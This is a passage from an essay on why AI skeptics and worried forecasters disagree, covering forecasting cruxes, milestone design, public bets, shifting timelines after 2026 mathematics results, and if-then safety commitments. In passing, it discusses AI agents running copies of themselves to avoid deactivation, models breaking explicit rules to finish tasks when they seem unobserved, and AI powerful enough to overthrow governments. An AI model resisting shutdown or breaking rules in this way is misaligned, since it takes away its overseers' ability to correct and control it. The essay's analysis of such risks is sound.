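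Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some concerned participants said it would make them *less* worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. One skeptic objected that the models might only barely have the abilities, and that the discovery would prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

The question can't resolve "no" before the end of 2030, but METR or a similar group could establish a "yes" at any time by concluding that leading models have all three abilities. The Hugging Face incident is not enough on its own, because it doesn't show that OpenAI's agents could keep copies of themselves running while people tried to shut them down. Anyone who borrows this crux should also decide now what "avoid deactivation" means. It could mean renting computers from several cloud companies, so that a new copy starts whenever somebody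 stops an old one, or it could mean hiding inside a guarded data center, which is much harder.

### Milestones that would hardly matter

Some much-discussed questions had no informational value for the median person on either side. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030. Another was whether AI would write several review articles for respected journals and several of Apple's top ten apps.

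A question about mathematics was little better at narrowing the disagreement. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an open problem from either Hilbert's problems or the Millennium Prize problems. The median skeptic said 20 percent and the median concerned participant said 10 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the proof found with Claude in November 2026 seems to clearly settle the question as "yes". Yet the median skeptic had expected to put the risk at 0.12 percent after such a result and 0.10 percent without one. The median concerned participant had expected to put it slightly lower after such a result, at 20 percent instead of about 24.

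These were ten-minute forecasts about a hypothetical event, and people may react more strongly to a real one. Still, the forecasts give speakers reason to doubt that listing AI's achievements will persuade people.

### Why they still disagreed

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. When asked for the skeptics' best points, the concerned participants gave much the same list as the skeptics themselves: extinction would take many steps, killing everyone is hard, and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics could summarize the other side's arguments about as well. But people can summarize an argument without appreciating its strength, and three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group.

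According to the crux scores, different expectations about the years before 2030 explained only a little of the disagreement. The researchers asked about each question separately, so they can't say how people would react if several surprises happened together. In the 2022 tournament, too, specialists and superforecasters had often agreed about near-term progress while disagreeing about extinction. Both groups, for example, expected AI to win its first Mathematical Olympiad gold medal years later than it did.

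Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. These skeptics therefore did not doubt that AI would become very capable this century.

Like Narayanan, the skeptics doubted what would follow. The concerned participants' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that businesses would be slow to adopt AI. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop such powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent among the concerned.

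The last explanation was that the groups reason differently about almost everything. Skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and to say that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, and said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups believed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humanity would keep living safely beside something smarter than itself.

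### Whose change of mind counts

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 percent to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, halved theirs. The median skeptic gave those researchers' views no weight.

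Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign that something important had happened, rather than following out of blind loyalty. Either way, peers' opinions are a poor test for the two groups to share. The question about whether alignment researchers would become less worried was the worst at bringing the groups together. Claire, a skeptic who put the risk at practically zero, would not have moved whatever the answer. Riley, who put it at 30 percent, would have fallen to 15 if the researchers became less worried and risen to about 34 if they didn't. Claire gave the researchers only a 1 percent chance of becoming less worried and Riley gave them 20 percent, so by Claire's odds the two should expect to grow further apart.

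Two people designing a test should choose a judge they both trust, or a result that needs no judge. Otherwise the loser can reject the verdict without being inconsistent.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups gave much closer forecasts when asked about a wider range of harms over a longer time, as one participant had suggested. The question covered three outcomes: AI causes human extinction, AI at least halves the population, or AI brings average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance that at least one of these would happen within the next thousand years, and the median skeptic gave 30 percent.

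| When a severe harm first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in this period | 60% | 70% |

(The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100 because each figure is a separate median.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result, saying that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. That is true, and pointing it out can help a conversation start on friendlier terms. But the totals agree partly because the question combines very different harms. On extinction alone, the groups remained far apart. The median concerned participant gave a 12 percent chance that AI would deliberately cause it by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02 percent. Timing matters at least as much, because someone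 who expects trouble after 2200 can reasonably leave most of the preparation to people who will know far more about the technology. Also, nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead.

### People don't always know what would change their minds

Even the shorter forecasts were unstable. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI before 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such a pair of disasters would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 percent, which made them look like one of the strongest reasons for alarm. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median fell to 17 percent, below their starting estimate. Presumably some of them had realized that frightened governments might act.

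Another mismatch involved policy. Concerned participants often said that particular new rules would not change their estimates much, but several lowered their estimates because politicians began paying attention to AI during the project.

Someone's first answer about what would change their mind may be sincere but wrong. It helps to let them think it over, write down the estimate they would hold after each of the two possible test results, and check that these average out to their present estimate when weighted by how likely each result is. If they don't, the person has either misjudged the test or should change their estimate now.

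Each group had only 11 people, so the exact ranking of most questions may also be due to chance. Better questions may exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried another way of finding them, using interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 more questions.

### "A 1% risk is a high risk"

Many of the skeptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Blake, who put the risk at 0.2 percent, objected to the other group's name because Blake was concerned about the risk too. Another skeptic called the danger low at first glance but far too high given the stakes.

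Only three of the 11 skeptics ended the project with a forecast of 1 percent or more for existential catastrophe. But for a slightly smaller disaster, in which AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median forecast was 1 percent and the concerned group's was 32 percent. One participant argued that a 1 percent chance of this disaster calls for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because both are plainly too high.

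That goes too far as a general rule, because halting a whole industry needs a stronger case than inspections or emergency planning. But the two sides could stop arguing about the number for these smaller measures, since the skeptics' own figure is already high enough to justify them.

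## Which milestones were named in advance, and did reaching them change minds?

AI has reached many milestones people named in advance, often sooner than they expected. Several well-known forecasters have shortened their timelines in response, but most of them already thought very capable AI was coming. Committed skeptics have more often accepted that AI reached a milestone but disputed what that means.

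In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky describes a 2017 conference panel on which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel tentatively named two things, a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles that ask what a pronoun refers to. (In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?) At the time, systems scored 50 to 60 percent. The Winograd forecast was narrowly right, as language models reached about 90 percent in the summer of 2019, some months after the deadline.

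Asking for the *least* impressive thing makes the question hard. It's safe to say that AI won't run a country within two years, but naming the easiest task it will fail means saying where its abilities end. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't rest on a detailed picture of the near future. That is a fair suspicion but not proof, because long-range forecasts can be easier than short-range ones. People in Boston can be sure that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether next Tuesday will be warmer than today. A skeptic can also ask a believer to name the most impressive thing that AI will surely do within two years.

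### What makes a milestone usable

The Winograd forecast had a date and a score, so nobody needed to argue about whether it came true. But the forecaster didn't say what a high score would mean. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed the schemas as a test of common sense, and when models passed it, many researchers suspected the models of exploiting word associations. So a usable milestone needs a date, a judge, some protection against systems that pass without having the ability in question, and an advance statement of what each result would mean.

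In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman discussed why good milestones are hard to choose. Tests such as chess and the bar exam are easy to score, but they are usually proxies for other abilities. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliability that a practicing lawyer needs. Milestones based on the first time an AI does something encourage stunts. In 1984, for example, a publisher released a book by a simple program called Racter, and people were interested only because a computer had written it.

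Newman therefore preferred real tasks with economic value, but found that most of them have the flaw Cotra saw in counting open GitHub issues: the tasks left over are always the ones AI can't do. He called such milestones "self-polluting". For software, David Glazer, who commented on the essay, suggested measuring the share of closed issues that AI had fixed without help. That share would be a late and noisy signal, but it would rise as AI improved. Only two of the milestones Newman considered seemed to him to meet every requirement: acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

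He also proposed new theorems as a milestone, with the warning that the first few might be flukes. Several results across different fields would be strong evidence of an important new ability. AI has since met that standard in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, as Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

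Partial success is another problem. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on dated predictions, has a low bar and a high bar for each one. One prediction was that AI would make a computer game from a single paragraph of instructions. Two AI models rated the low bar as probably cleared, citing games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that people had done more of the work than the advertisements suggested. Nobody thought AI had cleared the high bar, which was ten hours of play as good as an admired text adventure. Two bars make it possible to record partial success, but a skeptic has no reason to accept AI models as judges.

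The person who would have to use an AI's work may be the best judge of it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a writer at the research group tried AI on tasks from their own work. One was to rebuild an interactive web page for a complicated economic model. The AI's version functioned, but had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The writer gave AI a 10 percent chance of succeeding on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by late 2027. Anyone who says AI is useless in their job could choose a task in the same way.

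Few people say beforehand how a result would affect their views. One person did so in an article listed among the sources for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* In the article's title, the author promises to shorten their timelines radically if an Anthropic model has really made the company's staff four times as productive. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle whether the condition was met, because staff can become four times as productive while a shortage of computing power holds their research back. Settling it would require measuring staff productivity.

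### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, has tried for years to get believers to commit to their predictions. In 2022 he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet on AGI. Musk did not reply, and Marcus (2022) wrote that people who publicly hype AI's near-term prospects should stand by their claims.

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. They chose ten tasks, none of them physical. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has also promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so the winner will in effect choose where all $22,000 goes. Brundage therefore needs to be about 91 percent sure of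 winning to expect to direct more than the $20,000 he is giving away anyway. Early in 2025, forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. But the bet has a looser standard, under which a panel of judges will decide whether AI *could* do each task with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. By that standard, some of the tasks look close. The judges have not ruled, so the right-hand column below is a rough reading of the public evidence.

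| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, including its twists and jokes | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel, reading between the lines | Probably within reach |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with nothing made up | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Close for simple puzzle games, open for the rest |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Open |
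| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Close when the result is easy to check |
| Write a Pulitzer-caliber book | No sign of it |
| Write an Oscar-caliber screenplay | No sign of it |
| Make a Nobel-caliber discovery | In dispute |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably within reach |

The evidence on games depends heavily on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on unfamiliar game-like puzzles, using standard software that lets a model keep notes as it plays. The same model scored 99 percent with different software. The bet allows "some degree" of tailoring to a task, so the judges will have to decide how much to allow. Most commercial games are also far larger than these puzzles, and Erdil, in the debate with Kokotajlo, expected AI to be able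 to beat any game on Steam only by 2027.

The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes both the progress in coding and its limit ("SWE" is software engineering). "Often" is weaker than the "reliably" in the bet, and a plain description from someone who can't program rarely comes with an easy way to verify the result.

The strongest evidence on proofs is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The bet requires something slightly different,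 translating 20 existing papers from different fields with no failures, but a system that can write 17 million valid lines has most of the necessary skill.

The number of tasks required may matter more than any of this. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, pointed out that if AI can't write the book or the screenplay or make the discovery, it can do at most seven tasks, and Marcus wins. He could win in a year when AI follows movies, writes legal briefs and produces large programs without a bug, which would astonish many people who doubted AI in 2024. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they didn't say what seven or two would show. The number of successes will be more informative than who wins.

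An earlier bet was easier for the side expecting fast progress to win. In 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet, at even odds, that no more than one of several events would happen before 2026. The list included benchmark scores, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, once again, a robot that can deal with the dishes. Any two events would beat them, so they could lose even if no robot could do the dishes. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point put their chance of winning at 8 percent.

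Alexander's own bet shows why it helps to have a judge. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he explained why he had bet a reader called Vitor that image generators would draw complicated scenes correctly by June 2025. One of the five test scenes was a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, but Vitor disagreed and Alexander had to withdraw the claim. He won in 2025 with a newer model. Vitor had said that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning it would take human-level intelligence, but few people concluded that AI had reached that level when the pictures were drawn correctly. Perhaps five pictures were too narrow a test of the problem, or perhaps the problem never required so much intelligence. The bet covered only the pictures, so it couldn't settle which.

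### Too slow about AI, and sometimes too fast

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI also scored higher than both groups expected on three benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the four results a probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

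The same improvements in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so this was closer to one large mistake than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. The same people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't generally expect too little change. Most of them would have done better by extending the existing trend on each question.

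Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares outcomes with forecasts from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. Most of the panel expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

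Todd counts himself among the people who were too slow. He had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He says he had assumed a pace between an older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as tiny, though it is a doubling and may predict more doublings.

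Forecasters were most wrong about research mathematics. More than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of something like this by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. However, he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, the prediction Narayanan would care about most.

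Even enthusiasts have been too slow about some things. For a survey by AI Digest, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to something like human extinction. Epoch AI reported how they did:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
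|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (small software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

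Respondents overestimated how fast AI would improve at software repairs and how fast public concern would grow, and they underestimated the growth in AI's hacking ability and revenue. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which it did. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so accurate benchmark forecasts for one year don't show which group is right about 2030.

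Scorecards of AI forecasts can give opposite impressions. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions. One, the Olympiad gold medal, came true. The other four failed: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code on schedule, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than every human by the end of that year. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. The two agree about many of the facts. The Ledger counts a late forecast as failed, which is the right rule for holding people to their word, but a prediction that comes true a year late is still a useful warning to somebody deciding how soon to prepare. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions,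 which are unlikely to be the most careful.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the best-known skeptical record. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. Many take the form "no earlier than". He predicted, for instance, that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. These predictions are real commitments, but only fast progress can refute them. The form suited his aim of countering hype, and self-driving cars did take much longer than their makers had promised. In his 2023 review, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Brooks wrote that he expected things to go even more slowly, overall, than he had five years before. He may still be right about robots, but AI soon made rapid progress in mathematics and software.

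### Who changed their minds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the clearest public reversals. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

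Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has hardly begun to ask deep new questions or open up new fields. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the purpose is to understand. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which a computer can test, so working through thousands of ideas would be far more useful to them than to mathematicians. Patel also cites figures from the companies. The OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research, up from under 1 percent in February. However,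 spending measures use rather than results, and Anthropic's figure depends on its own definition of "leads".

For a year and a half, Patel had argued that models are less useful than they look because they can't learn on the job as people do. That view had made him cautious, and he still held it. A reader told him that AI did nothing so impressive in the reader's own work, and asked whether Patel had a real job. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it was "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he had come to believe that AI research could speed up without that ability, so he and the reader could agree about AI's limits in the reader's job and still disagree about what was coming.

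Others moved in the same direction that month. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, a change Croxton (2026) covered in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", also shortened its forecasts sharply. It had lengthened them a year earlier, which makes it more believable than a forecaster who only ever finds reasons for alarm. At Redwood Research, an AI safety group, the person who wrote the article on large software tasks had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be much faster.

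Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was less impressed. Many of these people changed their forecasts when METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic, and he asked what they had expected METR to find. The companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. If forecasters could see what METR was likely to find, they should already have made most of the change. But it is reasonable to give an independent assessment more weight than a company's account of itself. Someone who thought METR was equally likely to confirm or contradict the companies' account had good reason to wait for the report and then change their forecast a lot.

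Nearly all these people already followed AI closely and took superintelligence seriously. Their cases show that evidence can move a predicted date from the 2030s into the 2020s, but they are weak evidence of how someone who thought superintelligence was science fiction would respond. Narayanan, who is closer to the skeptical end of the debate, has revised his view of how fast AI improves at hacking but not his view that its effects will be gradual.

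### When a success should change nothing

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI had arrived. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues mainly that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and that no current AI could have done it alone. Marcus adds that the written explanation is 250,000 pages long and has so far taught mathematicians no general lessons.

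Marcus has not changed his standard for a Nobel-caliber discovery. He and Brundage wrote two years earlier that such a discovery would count only if AI made it "with little or no human involvement". Because they put the condition in writing, his opponents cannot say that he invented it after the fact. He looks worse on a forecast about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that has since happened, and Marcus called that "pure fantasy", as Todd notes.

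In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and deny that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof at all. They define a proof as something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. Nobody can understand 17 million lines of code. Their definition wasn't made up to deny AI the credit, since philosophers have argued over the same question since 1976, when two mathematicians proved the four-color theorem by having a computer check more cases than any person could. The distinction matters for judging whether mathematics has advanced, but not for judging whether AI can find valid arguments that people can't. Someone worried about controlling AI should find a correct plan that nobody can follow more worrying than one that people can check.

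One fair way to distinguish the two kinds of objection is to ask for a prediction. If a test measured the wrong thing, a system that passed it should fail at some related task that the real ability would make possible. People who doubted that passing the bar exam meant much could predict that AI would do badly as a lawyer. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, and writing a brief without invented cases is now one of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks. The critics had found a better test, but they would be moving the goalposts if AI passed that one too and they then said, without making a new prediction, that legal briefs had never required intelligence either. Believers do the same thing when they call a test decisive and then, after a model scores poorly, say it only needed different software.

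Some critics say a result deserves no weight. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, examined METR's time-horizon measurements and concluded that they shouldn't change our views at all. That is a much stronger claim than it sounds, because it requires METR's figures to look the same whether or not AI was improving quickly at long tasks. Errors in the measurements are a reason to change our views only a little, but ignoring the figures entirely is hard to defend because the growth rate held up when others reanalyzed the data. The Riemann proof deserves some weight too, because even with a brilliant mathematician in charge, it is less likely if AI is about to stall than if it isn't.

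Experimental evidence suggests that news about AI changes people's standards for what makes us human. In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin had people sort human attributes into those that AI shares, such as using logic or recognizing faces, and those that remain distinctive to humans, such as having morals or a sense of humor. Other participants then read about either advances in AI or an unrelated subject. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human than the other group did.

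This may be reasonable, since people may notice what they value about humans only when a machine takes over the rest. But it suggests that a list of AI's achievements can lead a listener to conclude, contrary to the speaker's intent, that logic was never what made humans special. A listener can think that and still see that a system without a sense of humor might break into a bank. The speaker's best response is to agree about humor and return to the risk of a break-in.

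### More capable, or more dangerous?

People can change their minds about AI's abilities without changing their estimates of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, including AI risk. The specialists, who were more worried than the superforecasters, did better on the AI questions, but that doesn't show that their extinction estimate was also better. Only 38 of the 172 questions had answers when accuracy was assessed, and many of those had nothing to do with AI.

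Marcus and Brundage disagree about how soon AI will be general, but someone who wanted Marcus's support for a safety rule would not need to win their bet first. Brundage thinks rapid progress needs brakes, and Marcus worries about progress that outpaces work on aligning AI with human values. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, Marcus doubted that the world was ready for it and noted that it seemed harder to monitor than earlier models.

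People also mean several things by a "timeline". Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI has a certain ability from the time until it affects the physical world, until people can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. A milestone in mathematics is mainly evidence about the first. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separates some of these in an interview that Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also gives a 50 percent chance that pressing ahead as fast as possible ends disastrously. A listener can reject either estimate and still accept the other, but the two can't simply be multiplied, because only the first has a deadline.

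Yudkowsky treats the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence about both AI's ability and its danger. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that over three decades people had named such a proof as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before it arrived forecasters still expected it in 2035. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade but made by a process that may enrich it further. He argues that the methods should work on anything a computer can test, including making better AI.

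The proof supports the claim that AI will become very good at testable work, but that leaves a gap in the argument, because Patel reached a similar conclusion without Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster. The advance statements also conflict. FRI's participants, both worried and skeptical, had said in 2023 that a result of this kind would hardly change their estimates of catastrophe. Saying in advance how far a result should move a particular person's estimate, and why, is more useful than just calling it a warning sign.

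In their November debate, Kokotajlo and Erdil identified a second crux that no test of ability could settle: how well AIs would treat people if the AIs vastly outnumbered and outthought them. They also discussed how much comfort to take from current AIs, which by and large seem to be pretty nice, as Patel puts it. This crux calls for milestones about conduct. For example, two people could agree to check at the end of 2027 how often the leading models break an explicit rule when doing so would help them finish a task, in settings that give no sign of being a test. Each would write down beforehand how a rate of one in ten, or one in ten thousand, would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

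## Can people who disagree about AI's future agree on "if-then" policies?

People who disagree about AI's future can agree on many if-then policies, especially rules that impose little burden if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Agreement is harder to maintain once AI gets close to the capability that would trigger a rule, because test results are unclear and safeguards become expensive. Agreement also doesn't mean that either side has persuaded the other, since two people can support the same rule while one expects it to prevent a catastrophe and the other expects it never to apply.

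### A capability, a test and a safeguard

If-then commitments resemble agreed milestones, but they specify what somebody will have to do after a given result instead of what people will believe. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in a company that such rules would bind.

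His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer who can't meet these conditions should not release the model or even store it.

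The test is harder to specify. Ideally, researchers would ask two groups of novices to make the weapon, give only one group the model, and compare their success. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so Karnofsky suggests substitutes. Novices could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe. A human expert could play a future AI over chat, which would show where novices need help. The easiest option is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology. Answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through a project, so a model that fails the quiz is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

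Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments for discrete disasters that people can prevent, and thinks they work less well for harms that build up through many small incidents. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might justify such commitments.

### What a skeptic pays

Karnofsky presents the commitment as a compromise. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive soon can expect important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is far off or impossible can expect little beyond some testing.

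The testing does require skilled people, because a model that seems incapable may do better with different prompts or tools. Safeguards also take time to build, and Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that they apply when a model seems close to the tripwire. A skeptic who accepts the policy may therefore see effort spent on safeguards against an ability that AI never quite reaches.

An example with invented numbers shows when the bargain is worthwhile. Suppose a strict safeguard would prevent 100 units of harm if AI becomes dangerous and waste 30 units of benefit if it doesn't. A skeptic who sees a 5 percent chance of danger would refuse to impose it today, since the expected gain is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the expected waste is 0.95 × 30 = 28.5. If the safeguard applied only after a perfect test, nothing would be wasted and the skeptic should accept. The skeptic should also accept an imperfect test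 if it raised false alarms in less than about 18 percent of harmless cases, because 18 percent of 28.5 is roughly 5, the expected gain.

Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of danger would impose the safeguard today, for an expected gain of 50 and an expected waste of 15. They would do even better to wait for a perfect test, which would avoid that waste. But if the test missed more than 30 percent of dangerous cases, they would do better to demand the safeguard now. So whether the two people can agree depends heavily on how good the test is and on whether the safeguard would still work if it started only after the test.

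Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", according to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a 2024 post. A 1920 rule that applied only to jets would have imposed almost no burden if jets had never appeared, but it would probably have been a bad rule, because nobody knew how a jet engine would fail. Karnofsky accepts a version of this objection. He expects many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived after a year or two, and describes the work as prototyping.

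### What two opposing camps wrote together

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his "AI 2027" co-authors published an article with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day CSET workshop that July, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft based on conversations with the others, who revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

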